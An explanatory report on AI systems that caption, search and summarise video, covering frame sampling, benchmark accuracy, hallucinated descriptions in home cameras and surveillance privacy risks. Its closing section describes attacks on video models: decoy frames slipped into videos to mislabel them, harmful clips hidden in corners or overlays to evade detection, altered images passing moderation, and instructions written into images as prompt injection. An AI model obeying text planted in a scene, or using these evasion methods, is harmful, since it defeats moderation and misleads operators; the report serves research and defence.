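# Risks of AI systems that summarize and index large volumes of video

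## How software turns video into searchable text

Video search and summarization software converts footage into text and numbers that a computer can search. It takes footage from security cameras, police body cameras, phones or video platforms and produces written descriptions of what happens, alerts about events in progress, and summaries that cover hours or days. Police forces, companies, platforms and households then act on video that no person has watched. A wrong description can lead police to the wrong person, but accurate descriptions also carry risks, because a stranger could use them to find out where somebody walked on a given day.

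The software exists because people record far more video than anyone could watch. ABI Research's *New Advancements in AI and Edge Computing Energize Commercial Video Surveillance Market* (2023) forecasts 1.2 billion surveillance cameras worldwide in 2030. YouTube reports more than 20 million video uploads on an average day. According to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026), the research firm Omdia estimates that the platform holds 280,000 years of video and that the least-watched 99 per cent of its videos account for 9 per cent of viewing time.

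Security footage gets even less attention. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights organisation, Stanley (2019) observed that nobody ever watches the vast majority of it, because most of it contains nothing of interest. Hiring people to watch it does not help much. Stanley cites US Justice Department experts who found that most people's attention drops well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes in front of monitors.

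### From fixed lists to ordinary questions

The older software for this problem, which the industry calls video analytics, works from a fixed list. Engineers train a detector on a large number of labelled pictures of each thing it should find, and afterwards it reports those things and no others. Under a law passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics, the French government drew up such a list by decree. According to the French data protection authority, CNIL, the cameras could flag eight events:

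- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going against the flow of traffic
- entry into a prohibited area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- the start of a fire

A security officer who wanted a ninth, a lost child for instance, had no way to ask for it.

Older tools for reviewing stored footage condensed the playback. BriefCam, a product that Stanley describes, takes everyone who passed a camera over many hours and shows them together within minutes, so an almost empty path looks crowded. The operator can filter for red cars, cyclists or women, but still has to watch the condensed video.

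A video language model, often called a "vision language model", is an AI model that takes video frames and a text instruction and answers in text. It can often handle requests it wasn't trained for, because it combines image recognition with the general knowledge that language models gain from text. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, gives the example of a model that was trained without any photographs of zebras but might still find one in a video, using the knowledge that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. Users no longer have to choose from a menu and can give instructions as casual as "text me if the dog jumps on the couch". The models still make errors in their descriptions and have particular trouble with counting and spatial position.

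### One hour of footage, step by step

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes the Blueprint for Video Search and Summarization, a reference design that other companies can build on. Its documentation is a good guide to how the parts fit together, but it isn't evidence of how well they work. Customers can install the search, summary and alert functions separately. Suppose a warehouse runs all three on one camera above its loading bay, and a worker in a green jacket starts to climb a ladder 23 minutes and 4 seconds into the hour.

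A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames in that hour. Standard video language models can usually process less than a minute of video at a time, according to NVIDIA's *Video Summarization*, so the software first cuts the hour into short clips that it processes separately. In the warehouse speed tests in NVIDIA's *Video Summarization Performance*, a clip lasts ten seconds. At that length, the hour contains 360 clips, and the worker starts climbing in the 139th.

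Next, the software samples frames, choosing a small share of the video's frames for the model. The speed tests use 20 frames per clip, or 7,200 for the hour, which is one frame in fifteen. NVIDIA's *VSS Blueprint Architecture*, which documents an earlier version, gives an example that uses only 8 of the 900 frames in a 30-second clip. Those 8 frames are almost four seconds apart, so the model receives no frames of anything that happens entirely between two of them.

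The software converts the sampled frames into tokens, the units in which a model processes text and images. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. Each clip in the speed tests comes to about 9,000 tokens, so the hour comes to about 3.2 million. The model receives each clip's tokens with an instruction and writes a caption of at most 100 tokens, perhaps 75 words. The caption for the 139th clip might be "a worker in a green jacket climbs a ladder beside stacked pallets". The captions for the hour total at most 36,000 tokens, about one-ninetieth of the input, so the model has to leave out nearly everything, and the wording of the instruction affects what it keeps. If the customer turns on transcription, a speech recogniser adds the text of anything people said.

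Meanwhile, another model turns each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a clip or a sentence. Similar content has similar numbers. The stored captions, labels and embeddings, with their times and camera names, form the index that makes the archive searchable. In NVIDIA's *Search Workflow*, the embeddings expire after 48 hours by default, though the customer can change this period. The video remains after the embeddings expire, but no search will find it until someone loads it again.

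Now a supervisor types "a person climbing a ladder". The software turns the sentence into an embedding too, and compares that list of numbers, *q*, with the list for each clip, *c*:

similarity = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| × |*c*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a higher number means a closer match. By default, the supervisor gets the ten clips with the highest scores. Some clips will always score highest, so a search for something that never happened can still return ten clips unless a minimum score screens them out.

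This simple search compares whole clips and suits actions. For searches by appearance, such as clothing, colour or a carried object, the tool keeps separate embeddings of each person and object that the detector has tracked. When a query mixes the two ("a person in a green jacket climbing a ladder"), the tool runs the action search first and then re-ranks the candidates by appearance. In the chat version, but not the plain search box, a video language model also checks each result against every part of the query and marks the clip as confirmed or rejected.

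To get a summary, the user types in a scenario ("warehouse monitoring"), the events to track (falling boxes, a person entering a restricted area) and, optionally, objects of interest. The video language model captions the clips following those instructions, and a text model then merges the captions into a narrative with timestamps. In the architecture that NVIDIA documents, this second model works from captions and transcripts, not the images, so it cannot catch a wrong caption. If nobody listed ladders, the worker in the green jacket may well be missing from the summary. Summarising the whole hour takes one to six minutes, depending on the hardware, and in the fastest of NVIDIA's tests twelve hours of video took about ten minutes. The company suggests using the system for incident reports and shift summaries.

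Alerts are produced differently. An object detector follows people and vehicles through the live picture, and a set of rules checks whether someone has, for example, crossed a line, entered a closed zone or come too near a forklift. When a rule fires, the system fetches the clip from around that moment and passes it to the video language model, which marks the alert as confirmed, rejected or unverified and gives its reasoning. In another version of the design, the video language model processes the live stream continuously and raises alerts without a detector. The customer decides whether a person then looks at the clip. Human review means that a person checks the system's output before anyone acts on it.

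### How to count the mistakes

Precision is the share of returned or flagged clips that match what the user was looking for. If the ladder search brings back ten clips and six of them show somebody on a ladder, its precision is 60 per cent. Recall is the share of all relevant clips that the system returned or flagged. If the archive holds 24 ladder clips, the same search has a recall of 25 per cent. The supervisor can work out the precision from the results on the screen but not the recall, because the screen does not show the 18 ladder clips that the search missed.

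The base rate is the share of clips that show the event being searched for. A camera that runs for 30 days yields 259,200 ten-second clips. If one of them shows a fall, the base rate is one in 259,200, and a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary clip in a thousand will produce about 259 false alerts for the one real fall.

A hallucination is a description of something that is not in the video, such as a caption that puts a knife in the worker's hand when he is holding a tape measure. An omission is a description or summary's failure to mention something that is plainly in the video. A caption that mentions the ladder but not the second worker lying at its foot would mislead anyone who relied on it, even though it contains nothing false.

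In *Transform Video Into Instantly Searchable, Actionable Intelligence with AI Agents and Skills*, NVIDIA writes that simple similarity search over millions of hours of footage "quickly degrades in both precision and recall". The company has a reason to criticize simple search because it is introducing an alternative, a multi-step search with a checking model. The performance figures it gives for this alternative measure camera streams per chip and seconds per query, not how often the answers are right.

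### Finding a face and finding a description

Face recognition measures a face, compares the measurements with a gallery of faces the operator has already identified, and returns an identity or a list of candidates. A search by description or behaviour returns clips of everyone who matches a given appearance or action, without names. Stanley treats face recognition as one subset of video analytics, which is useful because public debate has often been about face recognition.

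Software can follow a person through video without recognising their face. In NVIDIA's design, a user can pause a video, select the box around a person, and get back clips of people who look similar. Matching a pedestrian on one camera with the same pedestrian on others is called person re-identification, and in 2019 Stanley still described it as hard for computers. The person's name can be found later through, for example, a number plate, a card payment, or a neighbour who recognises their jacket. The French Olympic law ruled out facial recognition and all other biometric identification but permitted automatic detection of events. A ban on face recognition alone would still allow searches by description.

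### Who uses it, and for what

Sellers mostly promise to save users time. Users can locate events "without watching hours of footage", according to NVIDIA's *Tools for Automatically Summarizing Long Videos and Extracting Key Activities with Timestamps*. Police could more quickly find a person or car that matches a witness's description. Flock Safety, a large supplier of cameras to American police, likely has more than 100,000 of them in the United States, though according to Rawlins-Wilson (2026), in *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*, no official count exists. Shops want early warning of theft, and warehouses want safety checks. NVIDIA demonstrates one such check on three ten-minute videos, using an AI agent that finds each climb up a ladder and reports whether the worker wore a hard hat and safety vest. Households want to keep track of the dog or notice children on the lawn.

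Video platforms need an automatic way to sort uploads, since no workforce could view 20 million new videos a day. Human rights archives have the same problem and less money. They collect phone footage of wars and protests, which is often badly labelled. Being able to search it for a type of weapon or a damaged building could spare an investigator weeks of viewing, much of it distressing.

Stanley, a critic of the technology, grants some of this. He counts automated lifeguards at swimming pools and environmental monitoring among the beneficial uses.

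### When attention was scarce

Stanley objects that this software removes a protection that the shortage of watchers used to give everyone else. Recording people became cheap decades ago, but watching the recordings stayed expensive. A person could therefore pass twenty cameras on the way to a clinic or a union meeting and remain "practically obscure", a phrase he takes from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision. That protection came from the cost of paying people to watch, not from any statute. Once software makes analysis as cheap as recording, the protection disappears, and he expects a society in which "everyone is watched". He compares the change to water that cools by a few degrees and turns to ice. The change also affects past recordings, because the software can index old footage from cameras that had no analytics.

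The cost part of the argument has held up well. In 2025 Stanley estimated that Google's Gemini model could analyse video for roughly 10 cents per hour of footage. At that rate, analysing a year of continuous footage from one camera costs $876, while a guard paid $15 an hour would cost $131,400 for the same hours. Analysing all 280,000 years of video on YouTube would cost about $245 million, which a government or a large company could afford.

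Stanley's forecast about behaviour is harder to assess. He expects "chilling effects", meaning that people who know software is evaluating their movements second by second will start to avoid anything that might get them flagged. This is a plausible prediction rather than a finding, because in 2019 he was reasoning from research papers and product claims, and he said that nobody knew which capabilities would succeed.

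By 2025 he worried that if the models stay unreliable but work well enough that people stop double-checking them, they could lead to false accusations. He also worried that if they become reliable, whoever runs the cameras can collect more information about people and enforce nearly any rule whose violation a camera can see. Plain-language instructions make abuse easier, and one of his examples of a possible command is "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood".

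Obscurity also protected a robber who passed the same twenty cameras, and his victim gained nothing from footage that no detective had time to view. Stanley's argument does not really answer this objection, and perhaps it does not need to, because both sides could accept a search for one robber on one night. They disagree about who else may search, for what reasons, and how far back. High cost used to limit searches, so nobody had to decide these questions. Now the answers depend on things like the 48-hour setting, which a customer can change, and on whether the operator keeps a search log of who searched the system, when, for what, and for what stated reason.

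France set limits by statute on the use of its Olympic cameras. According to CNIL, authorised agents had to check every alert before anyone acted on it, and nobody could cross-reference the data with other files. The law also required the experiment to end on 31 March 2025 unless a new law extended it.

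## What video models miss and misdescribe

A video language model can describe only the frames it receives, and it receives very few of them because of the token budget. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, write the budget as

N × P + L ≤ B

where N is the number of sampled frames, P is the number of tokens per frame, L is the length of the text instruction in tokens, and B is the most tokens the model can process at once.

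Raising B has limited benefit. NVIDIA's speed tests work out to about 450 tokens per frame. At that rate, a million-token limit allows about 2,200 frames, or 37 minutes of video at one frame a second, with no room left for a question. A full day of video at the same sampling rate has 86,400 frames. Developers therefore cut the number of frames, the tokens per frame, or both. The surveillance model in *Thinking with Cameras* (2026) takes at most 448 frames and 14,336 video tokens, an average of 32 tokens per frame. It samples two frames a second, so 448 frames cover less than four minutes, and frames from longer videos have to be further apart.

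### Events that fall between frames

If software samples N evenly spaced frames from a video of T seconds, the gap between frames is g = T/N. An event that lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment has a d/g chance of appearing in a sampled frame, or is certain to appear if d is at least as long as g. With 32 frames from a one-hour video, the gap is 3,600/32 = 112.5 seconds, so a ten-second event has a chance of 10/112.5, or about 9 per cent. With 128 frames, the gap is about 28 seconds and the chance is about 36 per cent. The event is certain to appear only if the software samples at least 360 frames.

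One frame may not be enough, though, because a picture of a worker halfway up a ladder doesn't show whether the worker is going up or coming down. To guarantee two frames from a ten-second event, the software must sample one frame every five seconds, or 720 frames for an hour of video.

NVIDIA's design avoids the worst of this by cutting the hour into short clips, each with its own budget, but it can still miss very brief actions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VideoACE*, wrote 1,000 questions about fast actions and marked the stretch of video that contains each answer. The median stretch lasts 0.9 seconds. At NVIDIA's 20 frames per ten-second clip, a stretch that long always includes at least one frame. At 8 frames per 30 seconds, the setting in the company's older example, the chance of including one is about one in four.

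*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing frames matter by auditing 115 video benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Thirty of these use videos averaging at least five minutes. On 18 of the 30, accuracy rose by at least five percentage points when a model received more frames, and on 9 it was still rising at 600 frames, the most tested.

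### Details that compression removes

Developers can also stay within the token budget by using fewer tokens per frame. An image encoder, the part of the model that turns pictures into tokens, divides each frame into a grid. A common method then averages neighbouring cells, which reduces a 14 × 14 grid to 7 × 7, or 196 tokens to 49. Each remaining token covers about 2 per cent of the picture. A phone in someone's hand at the far end of a car park covers much less, so it blends into the tarmac around it, and no later instruction can recover it. Some designs keep even fewer tokens. Cao and colleagues cite LLaMA-VID, which keeps two per frame.

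A video model with a fixed computing budget has to trade sharper frames against more frames. Song and colleagues gave one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, sharper frames in one run and more frames in another. Sharper frames helped more on 11 benchmarks, extra frames helped more on 3, and the gains were about equal on the rest. Sharper frames helped the model see small details in lecture slides and endoscopy, and extra frames helped it catch brief events. Camera networks involve the same tradeoff, since reading a badge calls for sharper frames and catching a quick theft calls for more of them.

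### Looking again

Models now accept longer inputs than they did a few years ago. In its tests on hour-long videos, *VideoNexus* (2026) uses a baseline that receives one frame a second, up to 2,048 frames, so the frames from a one-hour video are less than two seconds apart. If the same number of frames were spread over a twelve-hour shift, they would be 21 seconds apart.

A bigger change is that some models can now choose what to inspect. The model first receives a sparse sample of frames. Before answering, it can request more frames from one stretch of the video, a single frame, or an enlarged part of a frame. According to an estimate in *VideoNexus*, Google's version used about 464 frames per question on the hour-long videos, less than a quarter of the fixed cap.

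Zhang and colleagues measured how much the extra inspection helps. Their clips last just under a minute and show fights, sport, dance and other fast movement. Five models answered four-option questions about the clips, once from one frame a second and once with inspection tools. When asked how many left-leg kicks land on a body pad, all five answered wrongly from one frame a second and correctly, with three, after inspecting the clip more closely.

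The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Google's three models, first from the overview and then with tools.

| What the question asks | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which person acts | 61.3 → 84.0 | 78.7 → 92.0 | 80.0 → 88.0 |
| Who acts on whom | 71.5 → 78.2 | 81.2 → 87.9 | 86.7 → 90.3 |
| Which action comes first | 65.2 → 86.8 | 80.2 → 91.2 | 84.1 → 91.6 |
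| How often an action repeats | 36.9 → 75.0 | 42.9 → 76.2 | 42.9 → 69.0 |
| All questions | 65.6 → 79.8 | 75.4 → 86.4 | 80.8 → 88.1 |

Even from the same sparse frames, the stronger models were much better at identifying the order of events and who did what. They barely improved at counting until they could look at the video again, probably because a model can often infer order from the situation before and after, but needs a frame of every repetition to count them. Only 84 of the questions involve counting, so the gaps between the three models in counting may be noise.

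These scores probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. The questions mention roughly when the action happens, which a supervisor searching a night of footage usually doesn't know. When Zhang and colleagues removed the time references, Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.8 per cent with tools and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 73.0 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon also wrote the questions, although people reviewed them, and the test has no human score for comparison. Using tools to look again can also introduce errors. On one question about a grappling pose, all five models were right from the overview and wrong after using the tools.

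### Why models report what usually happens

A caption has to connect the frames it describes, and the model tends to connect them with whatever usually happens. Suppose one frame shows the worker in the green jacket halfway up a short ladder and the next frame, four seconds later, shows the worker on the floor beside it. The worker either climbed down or fell. Bayes' rule combines how common each explanation is with how well it fits the evidence:

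P(fall | frames) / P(climb | frames) = [P(frames | fall) / P(frames | climb)] × [P(fall) / P(climb)]

If workers climb down 999 times for every fall, and the two frames fit both explanations equally well, the odds are still 999 to 1 that the worker climbed down. A system that always reports a safe descent will be right 999 times in 1,000, but it will miss every fall, which is the event the company installed the camera to catch.

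A video language model learns from huge amounts of text which words are likely to come next, and it writes captions by predicting likely words too. Clear images can override these predictions, but blurred or missing ones often can't.

In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models describe outcomes that a video doesn't show. They chose 11 kinds of action with a predictable outcome, such as diving, jumping and throwing, and removed every frame from the outcome onward. Then they asked models to describe what the person did. A model that mentioned the outcome, such as a landing, had hallucinated it.

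Chen and colleagues also tested models on everyday actions with objects. For each object, they estimated P(action | object) by counting how often people perform each action with it, and used log[P(action | object) / P(action)] to check that the object makes the action more likely. They then picked clips in which someone does something unusual with the object and asked about the usual action. Because models tend to answer yes, they asked both whether the video shows the action and whether it shows no one doing it.

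Missing endings caused the worst hallucinations. Models that were good at recognising actions often failed to notice when one was absent. All ten models tested were open-source, so the results don't show how often the best commercial models make the same mistake.

*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, similarly leans towards answering yes. Its specificity, the share of "no" cases it correctly answered no, was 30 points lower than that of the open model Qwen2.5-72B.

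Cao and colleagues studied where a model loses visual evidence. They compared a small video language model, LLaVA-Video-7B, with its own image encoder on ordinary videos and on videos into which they had inserted violent, criminal or pornographic clips. The two did about equally well on the ordinary videos, but the encoder alone was clearly better on the altered ones. The evidence had therefore reached the model, but the part that writes text made too little use of it. They tested only one older model, and newer ones may handle this step better.

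Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, tried to rule out the background as a source of error by making 1,000 pairs of 15-second videos that look almost the same except for what the person does or the order in which things happen. On multiple-choice questions, people scored 89.2 and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.3. The videos are AI-generated, and the size of the gap is out of date because Google has since released stronger models.

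### How well models follow long videos

Many older benchmarks are no longer very informative. *InternVideo3* (2026), a small open model, scored 76.6 on EgoSchema, a 2023 test on which people scored 76. Song and colleagues found that on 35 of the 115 benchmarks they examined, a program that received no frames came within five percentage points of the score of a model that had the video, by exploiting patterns in the answer options, the question text or the other questions. When they shuffled the frames on 51 benchmarks, models kept a median of 96 per cent of their accuracy. A high score on a test where shuffling makes so little difference can't show that a model follows the order of events.

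Newer benchmarks are designed to close these loopholes. *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 videos that average 109 minutes and excludes every question that a text-only model could answer. For each question, it also gives the length of video that a person must watch without a break to be sure of the answer, which averages 16 minutes. To count how many times a man appears in surveillance footage, for example, a viewer must also watch the parts where he is absent.

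People scored 84.4 per cent on the visual questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 56.3 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. On counting, people scored 74.3 per cent and the best model scored 34.9 per cent.

Part of that gap comes from sampling. The commercial models received 128 frames per video, an average of one every 51 seconds. He and colleagues checked this by giving two of the tested models only the stretch that contains the answer. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points on questions that need less than half a minute of video. When the stretch was longer than 15 minutes, accuracy was often at or below its original level, so finding the right part of the video isn't the only difficulty.

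*Video-MME-v2* (2026) tests whether a model's answers are consistent by asking four related questions about each of 800 videos. When the four questions test the same skill from different angles, a model that answers n correctly scores (n/4)², so two right answers earn a quarter of the marks. When the questions form a chain of reasoning, answers after the first mistake don't count. Human experts scored 90.7 and the best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.4. Without sound, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38.2. The lower score is more relevant to security cameras, many of which record no useful speech.

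The strongest models of late 2026 do much better. Song and colleagues built a test from the 840 hardest questions that passed their audit. With tools for inspecting the video, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.5 per cent. Human volunteers scored 55.0 per cent, and the best of nine open models, without tools, scored 19.0 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.7 per cent with tools, almost 25 points behind GPT-6 Astra, so the gap that He and colleagues measured with Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably smaller today.

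Beating the volunteers is a weaker result than it sounds. The volunteers scored 68 per cent on questions about time and only 40 per cent on reasoning and knowledge, where some questions may require expertise that most people lack. Claude Opus 5, also among the models tested, had checked the answers against the frames when Song and colleagues selected the questions, which could favour it. All three leading models scored lower on videos longer than ten minutes, though GPT-6 Astra's score fell the least.

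Ordinary cameras also produce worse footage than these tests use. A camera above a loading bay, for example, films small, distant figures in bad light. He and colleagues accepted only videos of at least 720p resolution, and Zhang and colleagues selected clips that keep the participants in view. Most of the videos in *Video-MME-v2* have more than 10,000 views.

Some researchers do test on surveillance footage, but their tests are narrower. *VESSI* (2026), a proposal for AI support in criminal investigations, reviews several of them. One adds timestamped descriptions to UCF-Crime, a collection of crime footage. Another, VANE-Bench, tests whether nine models can spot and locate abnormal events in real and synthetic video. *VESSI* treats VANE-Bench as useful evidence about the models but notes that it doesn't cover a working investigation system. *Thinking with Cameras* scores event classification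 and captions on the CCTV-Anomaly benchmark, and answers to 1,190 questions on the UDVideoQA benchmark. None of these tests measures how often a current commercial model would misdescribe footage from a particular shop's or police force's cameras.

### What home cameras have reported

Households are also testing video models informally through their home cameras. Google's AI writes descriptions of recorded events, such as "dog barking and digging in garden", where the app used to report only activity or an animal, according to *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. When Google launched its newest cameras, it announced Home Brief, which condenses hours of footage into a short summary, and Ask Home, which answers questions about the video history.

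Some of the descriptions were wrong. Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025) reports that one summary described "Michael" taking out the trash, though users said the people named did not exist, and another called a man who lives alone "Sarah". Google replied that the features were in early access and that it was investing in more accurate facial identification. Poor identification may not fully explain these errors, because it can mix up two people whom a household has named but doesn't obviously produce a name that belongs to nobody there.

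Android Authority also relayed Reddit users' complaints about a Home Brief that described people in a house that had been empty for 24 hours, cats mistaken for raccoons, and a passing car's headlights mistaken for a person moving in the room.

*Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room*, a review that Ars Technica published in October 2025, describes a system that mistook a dog for a deer. After the reviewer told the system that it was looking at dogs, it reported wildlife less often but still sometimes described a deer that was "probably" a dog. It also sent an alert about a person in the family room when the camera feed showed nobody. Deer seldom enter family rooms, so the system more likely misread the image than followed language patterns it had learned, and no later step caught the implausible description.

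Ring, Amazon's camera brand, describes only the first few seconds of each motion event so that it can send the alert quickly. If a visitor walks up to the door, waits, and then tries the handle, the description may cover only the walk. Ring's help page lists poor light, fast movement, overlapping activities, bad weather and distance as common reasons for inaccurate descriptions. A burglary could easily involve all five. Digital Camera World's *Ring cameras now have AI commentary* found the descriptions useful but sometimes wrong, most often at the front door.

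These reports can't show how often the descriptions are wrong, because people post about odd descriptions and not accurate ones. The Verge ran Google's system in a family home for 72 hours and found the descriptions mostly accurate. But even if 98 per cent of descriptions are accurate, a home with 50 recorded events a day will get an average of one wrong description a day.

The technology has improved since 2023, when the Psync Camera Genie S wrote each alert from a single frame. TechRadar's *Is that a burglar in your home, or just the dog?* reports that the camera could usually detect people but often described them as carrying things they weren't.

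### Summaries written from descriptions

Small caption errors add up when software writes a summary from captions without rechecking the video. If each of the 360 captions for the hour of warehouse video has a 98 per cent chance of being right, about seven will be wrong. A summary that draws on 20 captions has about a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of using only correct ones, assuming that the errors are independent.

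The summary will probably have a higher error rate than the captions, because it keeps the ones that report something notable. Suppose that three events on the supervisor's list really happened, and that two of the seven wrong captions each report a fall that didn't happen. The summary then lists five events, two of them false, so an error rate of 2 per cent in the captions becomes 40 per cent in the summary. These numbers are invented, but the effect is another case of the base-rate problem.

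Omissions also build up with each round of summarizing. If a caption includes a particular detail 80 per cent of the time, and the hourly and daily summaries each keep it 80 per cent of the time, the detail reaches the reader about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Nothing in the daily summary shows that it was left out.

Separate captions also make it hard to keep track of people. If the worker in the green jacket steps into shadow, the next clip's caption may mention "a person in a dark coat", and without the images the text model can't check whether they are the same person. It may count one worker as two, or two workers in green jackets as one. The count can be wrong even when every caption describes its own clip reasonably well.

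Agreement between a product's features does not confirm that a description is correct. A Google spokesperson quoted in *Gemini in Google Home Keeps Mistaking My Dog for a Cat* said that Ask Home, Home Brief and the AI captions all rely on the same identification system, Familiar Faces. A wrong name can therefore appear in the alert, the evening summary and the answer to a question, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

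In one test, captions were enough to answer some kinds of question about videos, but not most. Song and colleagues had a small model caption 32 frames from each video without knowing the question, and Claude Opus 5 then answered from the captions alone. On 23 of 78 benchmarks, it came within five points of a model that had the frames, or beat it. The comparison is rough because the captioning model was weak and a different model answered from the frames.

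Letting the system go back to the video helps with some questions but not all. He and colleagues tested an agent that searches a store of captions and then inspects selected frames. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 inspecting the frames, the agent answered 52.7 per cent of 150 questions correctly, against 50.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 alone. It did better than GPT-5.2 alone on questions that need less than half a minute of video and worse on those that need between 3 and 60 minutes. The sample is small and the models are no longer current, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent that picks out separate moments can miss how they connect.

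Looking again also costs more. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon cost about $13 for 1,000 questions from the overview and $72 with tools. An operator with thousands of cameras will be tempted to run the cheap pass on everything and carefully inspect only the clips it flags. That inspection can remove falsely reported falls, but it will miss any real fall that the first caption left out.

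## Deliberate deception of video models

In deliberate deception, a person arranges a video, or the scene in front of a camera, so that people see one thing and the model reports another. An ordinary error rate is a poor measure of this risk. A model may misdescribe only 2 per cent of the clips it normally receives, but someone who learns what the misdescribed clips have in common can give every clip they make the same feature, and the model may then misdescribe nearly all of them.

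Uploaders of banned material benefit if a platform's software describes it as something harmless, and a shoplifter benefits if the description of the shop floor omits the theft. Other people want the software to flag someone else's harmless behavior or video as a threat.

An uploader controls every pixel and sound in the file, while a shoplifter can change only what the camera sees, such as clothing or a sign on the wall. Most research on deceiving video models concerns uploaders. *UNIVID* (2026) describes a moderation system for short videos that stores a model's captions and reuses them to look for new risks, so an uploader who deceives the model once can also affect later decisions.

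### Google's video service in 2017

In March 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran tested a new Google service that labelled the contents of videos (*Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*). They repeatedly inserted a still picture into three of Google's own sample videos, each time so briefly that viewers would hardly notice it. When they inserted a picture of a car into a film about animals, the service labelled the film "Audi" with 98 per cent confidence. They tried four pictures in each video, and the top label matched the inserted picture all twelve times.

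In a follow-up, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) worked out the reason. The service examined frames on a fixed schedule, so an uploader could make sure it processed only the inserted pictures. They warned that the same weakness could let an illegal video past a filter or make a search of surveillance footage miss an important event.

Researchers have proposed choosing frames at random. If one frame in a hundred is a decoy, a random sample of 100 frames contains about one decoy, and the rest show the real video. In their tests, random selection made the analysis harder to fool without making it less accurate.

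Google's old service returned labels, whereas video language models write sentences, and the newest can look at a video again before they answer. Sampling frames at even intervals is still common, though. Models also now take instructions in plain language, so a deceiver can try to instruct them with words inside the video.

### Harmful clips in plain view

Cao and colleagues tested whether five open video language models would notice violence, crime or pornography added to ordinary videos. They added harmful clips to 200 videos by replacing a short stretch of the video with the clip, showing it small in one corner throughout, or laying it transparently over the whole picture throughout. People could plainly see the clips in all three versions. The researchers asked each model whether the video contained the kind of content they had added.

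The table shows how often the models wrongly answered no, as a percentage averaged over the five models.

| Where the harmful clip appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of a short stretch | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Small, in one corner | 98 | 87 | 76 |
| Transparent, over the whole picture | 93 | 82 | 93 |

The miss rate was above 90 per cent in 31 of the 45 combinations of model, method and content. The lowest was 41 per cent.

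Cao and colleagues worry mainly about viewers who skim a video and rely on its summary to warn them. Their figures measure answers to a direct question, not summaries. The question probably made the task easier by telling the model what to look for, and a model that misses violence when asked about it is unlikely to mention it in a summary.

Some of the correct answers were also less reliable than they looked. When the researchers asked for the time, the place and a description of the crime, the models got the time wrong in every published example. One model placed an assault more than 100 minutes into a video that lasts less than three minutes.

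Cao and colleagues attribute the missed short clips to sparse frame sampling and the missed corner pictures to token compression. Neither explains why models missed the transparent clips, which filled every frame. They think models missed those because the full model makes weak use of what its image encoder detects, as their comparison of the two had shown.

All five models were small enough to run on two graphics cards. Cao and colleagues did not test commercial models or models built for long videos, but they expected similar weaknesses in them, partly because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro sampled only 16 frames per video. That reason is weaker now, because a model that receives a frame every second or two will rarely skip a clip long enough for viewers to notice. More frames do not help, however, when a model receives the evidence but leaves it out of its answer.

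### Commercial models in 2026

*Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on videos whose parts are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, two innocent scenes can make a racist comparison when one follows the other. In a check with 20 participants, people who watched the whole videos judged 96 per cent of them harmful, while people who saw only the separate parts judged 2.5 per cent harmful.

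OpenAI's GPT-5.4 detected 11 per cent of the harmful videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 21 per cent. When the instruction included a list of harm categories, the figures rose to 15, 44 and 38 per cent. The three models seldom flagged a harmless video, with or without the list. They often judged each part of a video correctly but failed to put the parts together, so sampling more frames would not solve this problem. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

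Tests on still images show that commercial moderation services can change their answer when the picture barely changes for a human viewer. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, altered pornographic images that the services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google had flagged as unsafe. One simple alteration, which left the images recognisable, got 44 per cent of them past Amazon's service, 8 per cent past OpenAI's and 6 per cent past Google's. Two other simple alterations got less than 5 per cent of the images past any of the services. OpenAI's service is built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the company's latest models.

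*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from newer chatbots. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, used through their ordinary websites, mentioned elephants when describing an altered picture of a pizza. The examples show that this can happen but not how often, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

### Words that a model treats as instructions

A video language model processes the operator's instruction and the video as one sequence of tokens. If a sign in the video contains an instruction, the model has to distinguish it from the operator's, and models often fail to do this. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection.

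The earliest attacks used misleading labels. According to *QuISE* (2026), researchers showed in 2021 that a written label could override a picture's actual content. Later work used text in images to give a model a different task. More capable models can be more vulnerable. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), every model tested could read text placed on a picture of a tiger, but only the larger ones followed it, because they were better at following instructions in general.

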